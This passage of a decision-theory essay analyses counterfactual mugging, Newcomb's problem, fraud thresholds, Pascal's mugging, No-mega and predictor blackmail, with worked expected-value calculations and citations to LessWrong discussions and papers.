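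Before the flip, a payer has an even chance of losing *C*, and an even chance of a winning flip, after which the prize arrives with probability *a*. A refuser never loses *C*, but still collects the prize after a winning flip whenever the counterpart mistakes them for a payer. So

value of paying = ½(*aR* − *C*),

value of refusing = ½*bR*,

and paying beats refusing by

½((*a* − *b*)*R* − *C*).

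This is positive exactly when *a* − *b* is greater than *C*/*R*. We call *a* − *b* the counterpart's discrimination, which is how much more likely it is to predict payment from a payer than from a refuser. If the counterpart is right about payers and refusers with the same probability *r*, then *a* = *r* and *b* = 1 − *r*, so its discrimination is 2*r* − 1.

| Sum asked and prize | Discrimination needed | Accuracy needed, if equal for payers and refusers |
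|---|---|---|
| $100 and $10,000 | 1% | 50.5% |
| $1,000 and $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| $1 and $10 | 10% | 55% |

The stakes in the last row come from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), which uses much less generous odds. Even at those odds, the counterpart's predictions need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Newcomb's problem has the same threshold. Taking one box gives up a certain $1,000 and raises the chance of winning $1 million from *b* to *a*. The coin in the coin-flip bet doesn't change the threshold, because it halves both the expected cost and the expected prize. The statistician Radford Neal finds in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that an evidential decision theorist should take one box once the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For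 Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports simulations with stakes that put the threshold at 55%. The learning agent took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below that and one box when it was above.

These figures are lower than many people expect. Robert Nozick, who first published Newcomb's problem, presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% accurate. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do. In the coin-flip bet at Nesov's stakes, if the counterpart is 60% accurate about both payers and refusers, the expected value of paying, calculated before the flip, is $950 higher than that of refusing.

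The formula assumes that the bettor values money in proportion to its amount. Otherwise, *C* and *R* should stand for how much the loss and the prize matter to the bettor. For example, someone who risks a hand to save their life, and thinks losing the hand would be 30% as bad as dying, needs a discrimination above 30%. The formula applies only before the flip. After a losing flip, paying costs the bettor *C* no matter how well the counterpart predicts.

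### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose that 95% of bettors would refuse to pay, and the counterpart predicts refusal for everyone. It is right 95% of the time, but *a* and *b* are both zero, so payers never get the prize and lose $50 on average. By comparison, a lenient counterpart might predict payment for 90% of payers and 60% of refusers.

| Counterpart | Overall accuracy | Discrimination | Advantage of paying, before the flip |
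|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts refusal for everyone | 95% | 0 | −$50 |
| Lenient | 42.5% | 30% | +$1,450 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | +$4,950 |

The lenient counterpart is wrong more often than it is right, but paying is still clearly the better policy. Most of the counterpart's mistakes consist of rewarding refusers, and it rewards refusers less often than it rewards payers.

This ambiguity also affects Newcomb's problem. According to Neal, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that high overall accuracy doesn't give the problem a definite answer. If one kind of chooser is rare, a predictor can be right nearly all the time and still predict that kind poorly. Neal avoids this by stating accuracy separately for people who take one box and people who take both.

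Estimating *a* and *b* from past plays is harder here than in Newcomb's problem, where every play reveals both a prediction and a choice. To make an estimate possible, the counterpart would have to write down a prediction before every flip and, when the bettor lost, reveal it only after the bettor had answered. Since the coin is fair, the losers are a random half of all bettors, so comparing their answers with the predictions would give an estimate for everyone.

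### When the crowd's figures don't apply

A counterpart can separate payers from refusers well across a population even if its prediction for each person doesn't depend on what that person would do. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor that goes by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Suppose that equal numbers of Scots and English people take the bet, and that 90% of the Scots and 10% of the English would pay after a losing flip. The counterpart predicts that every Scot will pay and everyone English will refuse. Then *a* is 90%, *b* is 10%, and by the formula, paying seems to be worth $3,950 more than refusing.

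But a Scot collects the $10,000 after a winning flip whether or not she would have paid, so *a* and *b* are both 1 for her, while both are 0 for an English bettor. Each of them gains an average of $50 by refusing.

So the bettor needs the values of *a* and *b* that hold given everything they know about themselves. Neal similarly requires, as part of Newcomb's problem, that nothing the chooser knows should change how likely the prediction is to be correct, given the choice. He shows how easily this fails with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. A contestant says that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty.

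Neal tries to fix the story by making her a new student who hasn't heard her classmates' views. She might then treat her own choice as a sign of what they would do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer, she may think she is unlike the others. Cassandra could be 99% accurate about philosophy students without being any good at predicting former intelligence officers. Thinking herself an exception is less plausible if Cassandra's accuracy is very high, because people can more easily believe they belong to an unusual 10% than to an unusual 0.01%.

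Even where the repair works, the student's choice is only evidence of the prediction. An evidential decision theorist counts that evidence towards *a* − *b*. A causal decision theorist asks whether adopting a different policy would have changed the prediction, and here it would not have. Neal sides with the causal theorist in such cases. In the coin-flip bet, whether a different policy would have changed the prediction depends on how the counterpart makes its predictions.

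### Four ways to predict a bettor

The bettor makes no decision after a winning flip, so the counterpart can only predict the bettor's policy. A brain scan that detected decisions as they formed would not help. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, recommend treating all accurate predictions as depending on the agent's decision rule rather than on the decision itself. Otherwise, an agent that sees the prediction can do the opposite, which makes an accurate predictor impossible. This problem does not arise in the coin-flip bet, because a bettor who has lost sees the coin but not the prediction.

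In *Achilles Heels*, the counterpart has the agent's source code and checks whether the agent would have paid. If the code had led to refusal, the check would have found that, so the prediction depends on the agent's policy. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls this link subjunctive dependence. The agent and the predictor compute the same mathematical function, so they get the same result. But this requires the counterpart to follow the code through to its answer. If it only recognises the kind of agent and assumes that all agents of that kind pay, the prediction depends on the agent's identity rather than its policy, as *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* points out for Newcomb's problem. An agent of that kind could then refuse and still get the prize.

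Even if the counterpart reads the code perfectly, always paying may not be the best policy for a bettor who can act at random. Suppose the counterpart awards the prize to anyone who is at least 50% likely to pay. A bettor who pays exactly half the time then gets the prize after every winning flip and loses only $50 on average after a losing one. Before the flip, this policy is worth $4,975, which is $25 more than always paying. The counterpart can remove this advantage by awarding the prize with a probability equal to the bettor's chance of paying. The bet is then worth that chance times $4,950, so always paying is best.

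The counterpart can also predict the bettor by simulating them. A faithful simulation changes its answer when the bettor's policy changes, and Neal argues that nothing else could predict people almost perfectly. Simulation also gives the bettor the separate reason to pay already discussed, that they may be the simulation. The method fails against a bettor who can detect whether they are in a simulation. They can pay if simulated and refuse if real, which lets them keep the $100 and still collect the $10,000 after every winning flip. For that bettor, *b* is 1 and the counterpart's discrimination is zero. If the counterpart also bases its choice on a prediction by the bettor, the two may have to simulate each other, which is a separate problem.

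**Judging from traits.** If the predictor judges by a trait the bettor cannot control, changing policy does not change the prediction. Nationality is one such trait, and *Pragmatic FDT* gives another, a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes. A trait the bettor can fake is no better for the counterpart. The post remarks that the English could profit by faking a Scottish accent, but this would work only if the accent fooled the predictor, which would then really be judging by accent rather than nationality.

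A shrewd judge of character falls somewhere between this and reading the decision procedure. Yudkowsky's driver, who reads faces, can watch the hitchhiker answer a question about paying. The counterpart in Nesov's bet has less evidence, because the bettor has never heard of the bet. It must judge the bettor's general character instead. *Pragmatic FDT* concludes that one should usually take both boxes against a merely shrewd human. That seems too hasty at the stakes discussed here, where paying is the better policy if being the sort of person who pays makes the judge even two percentage points more likely to predict payment.

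In the LessWrong discussion *Is Omega Impossible?*, a commenter imagines a predictor that asks people what they will do and believes them. This may well beat chance, because some people are honest. If every payer says they would pay, and 60% of refusers falsely say the same, the discrimination across the crowd is 40%. But a bettor willing to lie can promise to pay, then refuse after losing and collect after winning, so the prediction depends on their words rather than their policy. If a bettor can't or won't lie, changing their policy changes what they say, and the method works.

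Another commenter was confident they could predict Yudkowsky's choice from his public writings. Someone replied that a person who knows the prediction rests on their old writings is free to do something else. The commenter's test was whether the predictor's model is enough like you to do whatever you now decide to do. This test works for all four methods.

MacAskill thinks differences of this kind are a problem for functional decision theory. His argument starts with a natural process that merely correlates with people's choices and makes it slightly more like a reasoning predictor at each step. At some step the theory must switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one, although almost nothing has changed. If the prediction's dependence on the bettor's policy grows gradually, the switch is harmless, because it comes where *a* − *b* equals *C*/*R* and the two policies are worth the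 same. But MacAskill's objection still holds against a version of the theory that counts a correlation in full when the predictor runs the agent's algorithm and ignores it otherwise, because *a* − *b* then jumps from zero to a large value.

### A predictor who knows no more than the bettor

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) also works out discrimination, for Newcomb's problem, from how much the predictor knows. It divides the chooser into a part that forms beliefs and a part that decides. The believing part isn't certain what the deciding part will do, and gives taking one box a probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1. The chooser believes that the predictor follows Bayes' rule, shares her prior, and has all her data and perhaps more. From these data the predictor calculates its own probability, ω, that she will take one box, and it then fills the opaque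 box with probability ω.

She doesn't know ω. She expects it to equal *p* on average, with a variance σ² that measures how far the predictor's extra data might move it. If she takes one box, a high ω becomes more likely, and the chance that the box is full rises to *p* + σ²/*p*. If she takes both, it falls to *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*). Subtracting gives

*a* − *b* = σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Hoang proves that the agent expects at least as much from taking one box as from taking both exactly when this ratio is at least the sum in the transparent box divided by the prize. This is the threshold derived above, with the discrimination computed from the predictor's advantage in knowledge.

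If she thinks the predictor has only her own data and prior, she already knows that ω equals *p*, so σ² is zero. Her choice then gives no further evidence about the box, and she prefers to take both boxes however large the prize. If she is instead sure that the predictor is almost certain which choice she will make, the ratio approaches 1 and she prefers one box whenever the prize is larger than the sum in the transparent box. Her preference depends on what she believes about the predictor, so two people facing the same predictor can reasonably differ.

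Hoang does not discuss the coin-flip bet, but the result carries over to it before the flip. Let *p* be the bettor's probability that she would pay after losing, let ω be the counterpart's, and let the coin be independent of both. Paying then beats refusing by

½(*R*σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − *C*).

If she gives herself an even chance of paying and thinks the counterpart's extra data will move its estimate to either 60% or 40%, then σ² is 0.01, the discrimination is 4%, and paying is worth $150 more than refusing at Nesov's stakes. (If the counterpart paid everyone it rated above 50%, instead of drawing lots, its discrimination would be 20% and the advantage $950.) If she thinks it has no extra data, paying loses her $50 on average.

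After a losing flip the result no longer holds, because her choice can't be evidence of a prize she knows she has missed. Hoang's method has her use everything she has observed, so she expects −*C* from paying and 0 from refusing, even if the counterpart is almost omniscient. To pay, she would have to choose updatelessly. MacDermott and colleagues note that choosing decision rules instead of acts doesn't make an agent updateless if it still takes its observations into account.

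*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* also describes a problem in which nobody can be confident of choosing well. A predictor who knows the chooser's beliefs puts the only prize in one of *n* boxes, picking a box that she thinks she has at most a 1/*n* chance of taking, so she must expect at least a 1 − 1/*n* chance of choosing wrongly. The coin-flip bet doesn't have this difficulty, because the counterpart rewards a bettor for being predictably willing to pay.

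The assumptions about data limit the main result. A chooser who knows everything the predictor knows and more still prefers both boxes, provided that, given her data, the draw that fills the box is independent of her choice. In the most realistic case, each side knows things the other doesn't. Hoang expects the same general pattern there but doesn't prove it. He also conjectures that a sufficiently well-informed predictor would still favour taking one box if the chooser and predictor started from different priors.

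A counterpart with no secret facts about the bettor may still be better informed than she is if it has done more computation. Suppose both have a full copy of the bettor's program, but only the counterpart has run it to the end. The counterpart knows the answer, while the bettor is still working it out. Hoang accepts that purely Bayesian reasoning leaves out this sort of uncertainty.

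## How could the bettor know that the offer is honest?

Even a bettor who is sure that an honest counterpart would predict well has to ask whether this one is honest. A fraud can make the same request without having a coin, $10,000 or any skill at prediction.

### How many frauds the bet can bear

Suppose that a share *f* of the counterparts a bettor might meet are frauds, who always ask and never pay. The others flip a fair coin, predict perfectly and keep their word. A bettor whose policy is to pay loses *C* to every fraud and gains an average of (*R* − *C*)/2 from every honest counterpart. Before the bettor meets anyone, the policy is therefore worth

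(1 − *f*) × (*R* − *C*)/2 − *f* × *C* = ½((1 − *f*)*R* − (1 + *f*)*C*).

A policy of refusing is worth nothing against either kind of counterpart, so paying is better exactly when

(1 − *f*)*R* > (1 + *f*)*C*.

This holds when *f* is below (*R* − *C*)/(*R* + *C*). At $100 and $10,000 that is 9,900/10,100, or about 0.98.

Frauds can make up an even larger share of the people who ask for money before paying becomes a losing policy. An honest counterpart asks only after a losing flip, which is half the time, while a fraud asks every time. Frauds therefore make 2*f*/(1 + *f*) of all requests, which is 1 − *C*/*R*, or 99%, at the threshold. Each honest request is matched, on average, by one winning flip that earns the payer *R*. If one request in a hundred is honest, the payer pays $100 a hundred times for each $10,000 received, and breaks even.

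| Frauds among counterparts | Frauds among those who ask | Value of paying, per counterpart met |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | +$4,950 |
| 50% | 67% | +$2,425 |
| 90% | 95% | +$405 |
| 98% | 99% | +$1 |
| 99% | 99.5% | −$49.50 |

At Yudkowsky's stakes of $1,000 and $1 million, up to 99.9% of requests may be fraudulent, and at stakes of $1 and $10, up to 90%. (If honest counterparts predict imperfectly, *R* has to be multiplied by their discrimination. A discrimination of 10% raises the share of requests that must be honest from 1% to 10%.)

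A bettor who knows what share of requests come from frauds should compare that share with 99%, so at 98.5% the policy of paying is still worth having. Putting 0.985 into the formula as *f* would wrongly lead the bettor to refuse, because the formula already accounts for frauds asking more often.

Like the accuracy threshold, this limit holds only from the standpoint before the flip.

### Why the margin is fragile

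A bettor can tolerate a larger share of frauds when the prize is larger, and a fraud can claim any prize it likes. If it claims that it would have paid $1 million, a bettor who accepted that figure would pay even if 99.99% of such requests were fraudulent. A fraud refused at $10,000 would only have to claim a larger prize.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells a story with the same weakness. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the promised sum, since any chance that he is honest, however small, seems to justify the deal if the sum is large enough. Pascal first objects that the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than a smaller amount, and doubts that the mugger even has that much.

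In a reply to Bostrom, Baumann (2009) argues that it is extremely implausible that the probability of the mugger keeping his promise is independent of the amount promised. If the probability falls faster than the promise grows, a bigger promise is a worse deal. The same reasoning applies to the coin-flip bet. Let *h* be the share of requests with a claimed prize of *R* that are honest. Paying is worthwhile when *h* × *R* is greater than *C*. If 2% of the requests with a claimed prize of $10,000 are honest, payers get back an average of $200 for each $100 they pay. If only one in 20,000 of those with a claimed prize of $1 million is honest, they get back an average of $50, so paying is not worthwhile.

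*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, rejects Baumann's solution. The mugger says he will produce the reward by magic, and someone with such magic could produce a large reward as easily as a small one. On this view, Pascal's belief should depend on whether the mugger has the magic, not on the size of the reward. The same argument could be made about Omega, because a being that can predict people perfectly could presumably find $1 million as easily as $10,000.

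But this reply covers only the counterpart's ability to pay. Only an honest counterpart has to hand over the prize it names, so a fraud can name a large prize as easily as a small one. If honest counterparts show any restraint in what they offer, frauds will be more common among the larger claims, even if everyone has the same magic.

A bettor with limited money may also go broke before meeting an honest counterpart. A response to the same post points out that if Pascal pays every mugger, he is far more likely to lose everything to charlatans than to meet an honest mugger. In the coin-flip bet, when 98% of counterparts are frauds, a bettor who always pays gains $1 per meeting on average, but 99 meetings in 100 end in a request and only one in a prize. A bettor who starts with $1,000 can pay ten requests. The chance that the first ten meetings all bring requests is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so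 this bettor will probably run out of money before seeing any prize.

The most serious weakness is that *f* depends on the bettor's policy. Each honest counterpart is worth $4,950 to a payer, which covers the cost of 49.5 frauds. Suppose a bettor meets ten honest counterparts and a hundred frauds in a year. Paying them all is worth 10 × $4,950 − 100 × $100 = $39,500. If people then hear that the bettor pays, and a thousand frauds turn up the next year, the same policy loses $50,500. The bettor breaks even at 495 frauds, but more will keep coming because each can still collect $100 for the price of a phone call. The commenter who posed as Omega under *Counterfactual Mugging* reached every reader with a single message.

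Refusers don't attract frauds but payers do, so someone deciding whether to become a payer should use the value of *f* that a payer would face. Keeping the policy secret may help, since an honest counterpart can predict the bettor without an announcement and an ordinary fraud can't. A fraud that predicts well would still find the payers and would approach only them.

### Can anything prove that the counterpart is honest?

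Omega's request sounds like a scam to many people at first. A stranger describes a large sum of money, explains why the listener can't see it, and asks for a small sum now. People who hand over money on such terms usually lose it, so paying looks like a bad rule to follow.

In one respect, a fraudulent coin-flip bet is harder to detect than an ordinary scam. The victim of an advance-fee fraud pays $100 for a promised $10,000 and discovers the fraud when the money doesn't come. Omega promises nothing after a losing flip, so a bettor who pays a fake Omega can't detect the fraud from what happens next, because an honest Omega would also take the $100 and leave.

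Payers who meet many counterparts can judge how honest they are by how often they give prizes. If every counterpart were honest, about half of the meetings would bring a prize, and ten requests for payment in a row would have a probability of 1/1,024. If 95% of meetings bring requests, then about 90% of counterparts are frauds. Nesov's bettor has only one meeting, which brings a request, so they have no such record.

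Evidence of honesty has to be more likely to come from an honest counterpart than from a dishonest one. Omega could offer some other proof, such as turning the sky green with purple spots or predicting everything the bettor does for an hour, but this would show only that it is powerful, because a dishonest being with the same powers could do the same things. Such a being could also forge a long record of kept promises, and perhaps the memories of the people who vouch for it.

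Defenders answer that this objection proves too much, because a being that can forge anything could also hide its powers, and people would then have to distrust the evidence that no such beings are around. This is a fair reply to someone who would never believe a powerful being about anything, but it doesn't give the bettor a reason to think that this one is honest.

A green sky rules out the ordinary swindler, who can't produce one, and leaves powerful beings that may be honest or lying. By the fraud calculation, the bettor needs only one in a hundred of the powerful beings that make this request to be honest. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* asks what an omnipotent agent would want with $100. Having no obvious use for the money makes such a being less likely to lie for gain, but it also makes an honest offer harder to understand. The bettor has to guess at the motives of a being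 unlike anyone it has met, and 1% is neither obviously too high nor obviously too low as an estimate of how many are honest.

Other commenters there raised the stakes until Omega was asking for fifteen murders. One replied that someone who seems to receive such an offer is more likely to have gone insane than to have really received it. A follow-up imagines a world where everyone knows Omega and has long seen it keep promises of this type, so believing in it is not a sign of insanity. Its author felt much less uncomfortable with that version and concluded that some of what had seemed a purely ethical constraint was social.

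Multiplying the loss and the reward by the same amount leaves the 1% threshold unchanged. But the kind of person who reports such a request changes with the stakes. Nearly everyone who believes that a superhuman being has told them to kill is deluded, so a bettor who hears that request should expect to be deluded too.

### What the stipulation concedes

The usual reply to these doubts is that Nesov stipulates that the offer is honest, so asking how the bettor knows this changes the subject. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* explains that the trustworthiness clause is meant to keep other situations from influencing the decision.

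This is a reasonable way to isolate the question of whether a lost chance should count. But the verdict applies only to bettors who know what Nesov's bettor knows, and one commenter under his post saw no way anyone could ever know it. A person may therefore accept everything that updateless decision theory says about Omega and still refuse a stranger's request, because they believe that more than 99% of such strangers are lying. Someone who pays the stranger can't use the thought experiment to show that the stranger is honest, which is the one fact that would make paying sensible.

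The stipulation also creates a problem for the theory it is meant to test. The person who opened the discussion points out that the agent comes to trust Omega only after meeting it. An updateless agent chooses its policy without using what it learns from the meeting, so this trust seems to come too late to affect the policy. If the agent does revise its policy on meeting Omega, it is unclear why it should not revise it again on learning how the coin landed.

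An updateless agent can protect itself well against frauds by adopting a policy of paying only counterparts that pass a certain test. It can compare this policy with others in advance by estimating how often honest counterparts and frauds would pass. If every honest counterpart would pass but only one fraud in a hundred would, the expected gain from each honest counterpart would cover the expected losses from meeting 4,950 frauds instead of 49.5. The agent benefits from the evidence without revising its policy when the evidence arrives, and it still gives the winning flip its full weight.

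The answer works only against a fraud that has to come and ask the bettor for something, because the bettor can then test the fraud.

### No-mega

A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* gave the name No-mega to a rival of Omega that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega and nothing to anyone who would pay. No-mega is as truthful as Omega. It predicts what you would have done if Omega had asked you for the $100 and you had never met No-mega, and you have no decision to make when you meet it.

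The commenter then puts the two beings in a magic box with a number *p* written on it. When you open the box, No-mega comes out with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega comes out and flips its coin. You may commit yourself before you open it. Someone who would pay Omega gets (1 − *p*) × $4,950 on average, and someone who would refuse gets *p* × $10,000. Paying is better when

(1 − *p*) × $4,950 > *p* × $10,000,

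that is, when *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. Another commenter worked out a threshold of 9/29, or about 0.31, by setting the prize at 10 and the payment at 1. Both are cases of a general formula, (*R* − *C*)/(3*R* − *C*).

As the prize rises, the bettor can tolerate ever more frauds, without limit. But this threshold hardly changes, because No-mega's prize rises along with Omega's, and it never exceeds one third. Honesty doesn't help either. No-mega also tells the truth, so a bettor who meets Omega can believe everything it says and still have reason to refuse.

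Yudkowsky replied that he would have no usable reason to change his behaviour unless he knew about No-mega. Once he knew, he would collect only if No-mega predicted what he would do with that knowledge. This reply seems right about a being that nobody has heard of, but it doesn't resolve the magic box case, where you know about No-mega before you choose.

Another reply is that No-mega is less likely than Omega, whom the bettor has actually met. One version argues that seeing Omega while No-mega also watches and waits to reward you must be less probable than just seeing Omega, because it adds a condition. That is true, but the comparison doesn't apply to the case in the box, where No-mega comes out instead of Omega. Once Omega has come out, you can be certain that No-mega didn't, but an agent that dismisses No-mega for this reason should, it seems, also dismiss the winning flip.

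An updateless bettor therefore has to rely on the claim that No-mega was less likely than Omega from the start. The first answer in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* gives this reason for paying in reality. A second respondent, playing devil's advocate, doubted that these two probabilities are the only ones that matter, or that anyone knows enough to say which policy an updateless agent would choose.

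One commenter proposed a MetaOmega that gives you $10,000 exactly when No-mega would have given you nothing. If MetaOmega is as probable as No-mega, their effects cancel and paying is again the better policy. They seem equally probable because nobody has evidence for either, but this is also a guess, and a bettor who thinks one is slightly more likely can't check. Schwarz similarly argues that if somebody punished agents for following functional decision theory, an engineer would be wise not to build such an agent.

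No-mega is a more serious problem if it is a person rather than a spirit. An employer, for example, might refuse to put someone in charge of the accounts if she thought they would give $100 to a stranger with a story about a coin. She is a fair judge of character, she rewards people for what they would do in a situation they may never face, and a job with her could easily be worth $10,000. Such employers are more common than people who offer Omega's bet, so in ordinary life the assumption that No-mega is less likely than Omega may well be false. A bettor can reduce the problem by paying only when the evidence that the offer is honest would also convince the employer.

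### Honest counterparts that mean harm

A truthful counterpart can still offer a bad deal. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there will be a scandal. The researcher sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent wouldn't pay. In the message, the researcher truthfully explains all this but doesn't tell the agent which case it is in.

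An evidential decision theorist pays, because if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But its payment can't prevent a scandal. Before the researcher learns anything, a payer can expect to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, while a refuser can expect to lose $0.6 million. The researcher gets $100 million out of the payer in 99.6% of cases without ever lying.

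Soares and Fallenstein designed counterfactual blackmail as a problem for causal decision theorists. This time the researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only when quite sure that the agent would pay.

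| Agent's policy | What the researcher does | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if blackmailed | Releases the virus | $100 million |
| Refuse if blackmailed | Leaves the agent alone | $0 |

Once the virus is out, an agent that follows causal decision theory pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that selects the best policy would refuse to pay, so it never faces the demand. Refusing can still be the better policy when the prediction is imperfect. If the researcher mistakenly releases the virus against a share *e* of refusers, a refuser loses *e* × $150 million on average, which is less than the $100 million a payer loses as long as *e* is below two thirds.

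The same updateless reasoning thus recommends paying Omega and refusing the blackmailer, because the prediction of payment has different effects in the two cases. In the coin-flip bet, the coin determines whether an honest counterpart asks for money, so payers and refusers are asked equally often, but only payers get the prize. In the blackmail case, the prediction of payment causes the demand, so being willing to pay exposes the agent to the demand and brings it no benefit.

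Doubt about honesty also affects the two cases differently. If the virus might be a bluff, that is one more reason to refuse the blackmailer. If Omega's prize might be a bluff, that is a reason not to pay, even though paying would otherwise be the best policy. A fraud that tells Omega's story but predicts well and asks for the $100 only from people it expects to pay belongs with the blackmailer.

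Schwarz thinks it is bad advice to refuse blackmail. Suppose you can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer who is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting people, and you will never be in such a situation again. On his view you should obviously pay, because you are already being blackmailed and avoiding it "isn't on the table". The same forward-looking reasoning supports refusing to pay Omega, which saves $100, and paying the blackmailer, which costs $1. Schwarz grants that an engineer might want to build agents that refuse blackmail, but the engineer could do this by giving them enough pride that they would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. They would then refuse because of something they want now, and no new decision theory would be needed.

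An agent can also try to become a refuser too late. In a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself. A causal decision theorist declines to become a refuser, because nothing it does now can affect what the researcher's copy of the old code would do. If the agent is certain that the copy would also decline, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change, because a refuser facing the virus loses $50 million more than a payer. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein would like to build makes the change, because the copy will reason the same way and the researcher will see this.

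### What a neighbour supplies

Like Omega, Bob, the friend who bought you a losing lottery ticket, asks for $100 only after you have lost. The details of the story in *Counterfactual Mugging* show why few people would suspect him of fraud.

The company had printed a hundred tickets and had sold and checked all but two without finding the winner. It let Bob buy one of the two for you, partly for the publicity, and the neighbours were still at your house when you came home. You can ask any of them whether he paid $100 and said the ticket was for you. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, so buying it was a sound decision even though he picked the wrong one.

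The losing ticket proves very little, because a stranger could pick one out of the bin afterwards and claim to have bought it for you. The witnesses matter because they saw Bob take the risk on your behalf before anyone knew the result. Omega's bettor has no witness who saw the coin in the air or heard the terms before it landed.

Witnesses can't tell you whether Bob would have given you a winning ticket, so you rely on the friendship. If he had kept the $10,000, he would have lost a friend and his good reputation in the street, and you know from years of dealing with him how much he values both. These reasons to be honest would have applied at the moment of winning, when he would have had the most to gain by cheating. For Omega, Nesov stipulates honesty without giving any reasons.

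Repeated dealing gives you an ordinary reason to repay Bob, which the stipulation doesn't. As one commenter says, you want Bob to do the same again next time. If you refuse to repay him, he will let the next ticket go, so even a bettor who considers only future consequences may have $100 worth of reason to pay. The story helps explain how people come to accept such bets at all, since the arrangements that let you trust Bob also give you this reason to repay him.

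A second lottery comparison doesn't rely on a relationship between the two parties. In the LessWrong discussion *Does this particular thought experiment really have any practical application?*, someone imagines that you are offered a ticket at cost, and that it is worth more than its price. Buying it makes sense before the draw, but not once the ticket has lost. You hardly need to trust the seller, because the winning numbers are public. Someone objects in a reply that the example leaves out the predictor. Nobody's conduct before the draw depended on whether you would buy a losing ticket afterward, so being willing to buy one could never have earned you anything.

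Bob would hardly have bet $100 of his own money while you were out if he had expected you to leave him with the loss, so he too had to predict whether you would repay him. Your willingness to repay him now depends partly on what you think he would have done with a winning ticket.

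## Where does the infinite regress come from?

In the lottery story, you and Bob each have to predict someone who is predicting you. Omega's bettor doesn't have this problem, because Omega makes no choice that the bettor needs to predict.

### Why Omega causes no regress

Nesov fixed Omega's behaviour in advance. One can write it as a function *F* that takes the bettor's policy and gives what Omega does after a winning flip:

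*F*(pay) = give $10,000,

*F*(refuse) = give nothing.

The bettor tries each policy in *F* and compares $4,950 with $0. Omega has to predict the bettor, but an accurate prediction always matches the bettor's actual policy. The bettor therefore never has to ask what Omega expects, and its reasoning ends after one step.

A counterpart with its own interests can be just as simple. The selfish driver in Parfit's hitchhiker only needs to know whether the hitchhiker will pay in town, so his choice is again a fixed function of the hitchhiker's. By the time the hitchhiker decides whether to pay the $100, the driver has already given the ride, so the hitchhiker has nothing left to predict about him. A regress starts only when both sides want their own choice to depend on the other's.

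### A bet that either side can lose

Now suppose the favour between Ann and Ben still costs the giver $100 but is worth $1,000 to the receiver instead of $10,000. Half the time the coin picks Ann, who loses $100 if her policy is to pay. Otherwise it picks Ben, and Ann gains $1,000 if his policy is to pay. Before the flip, Ben's policy of paying is therefore worth an expected $500 to Ann, and her own costs her an expected $50. The same figures hold for Ben.

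| | Ben would pay | Ben would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ann would pay | Ann +$450, Ben +$450 | Ann −$50, Ben +$500 |
| Ann would refuse | Ann +$500, Ben −$50 | $0 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever Ben's policy is, Ann does $50 better by refusing, and Ben can reason the same way, so both may end up with nothing when they could have had $450 each. Updateless reasoning doesn't remove the dilemma, because these values are already calculated from before the flip. An updateless Ann agrees that mutual payment is worth $450 to her, but she still doesn't know whether Ben would pay.

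Prediction offers a way out, because it lets Ben make his payment depend on hers. He then has four possible rules.

| Ben's rule | Value to Ann if she would pay | Value to Ann if she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$450 | +$500 |
| Always refuse | −$50 | $0 |
| Pay only if Ann would pay | +$450 | $0 |
| Pay only if Ann would refuse | −$50 | +$500 |

Paying is better for Ann only when Ben's rule is to pay if and only if she would. So she has to predict his rule, not just whether he will pay, and he has to predict hers before he can choose his own.

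### The problem as Yudkowsky stated it

Yudkowsky described this problem for the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Timeless Decision Theory*. Against an opponent who can predict you accurately, you want to cooperate only if they will cooperate if and only if they predict that you will. Your opponent wants the same of you. Your decision therefore depends on your prediction of their decision, which depends on their prediction of yours, and so on, without ever reaching a fact about what either of you does.

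The number of possible rules grows quickly with each level of the regress. Ann and Ben each have two unconditional policies, so each has four rules for responding to the other's policy. There are then 2⁴ = 16 rules for responding to the other's choice among those four, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 for responding to the other's choice among those sixteen. Each level makes sense given the one below it, but neither player has a reason to stop at a lower level than the other.

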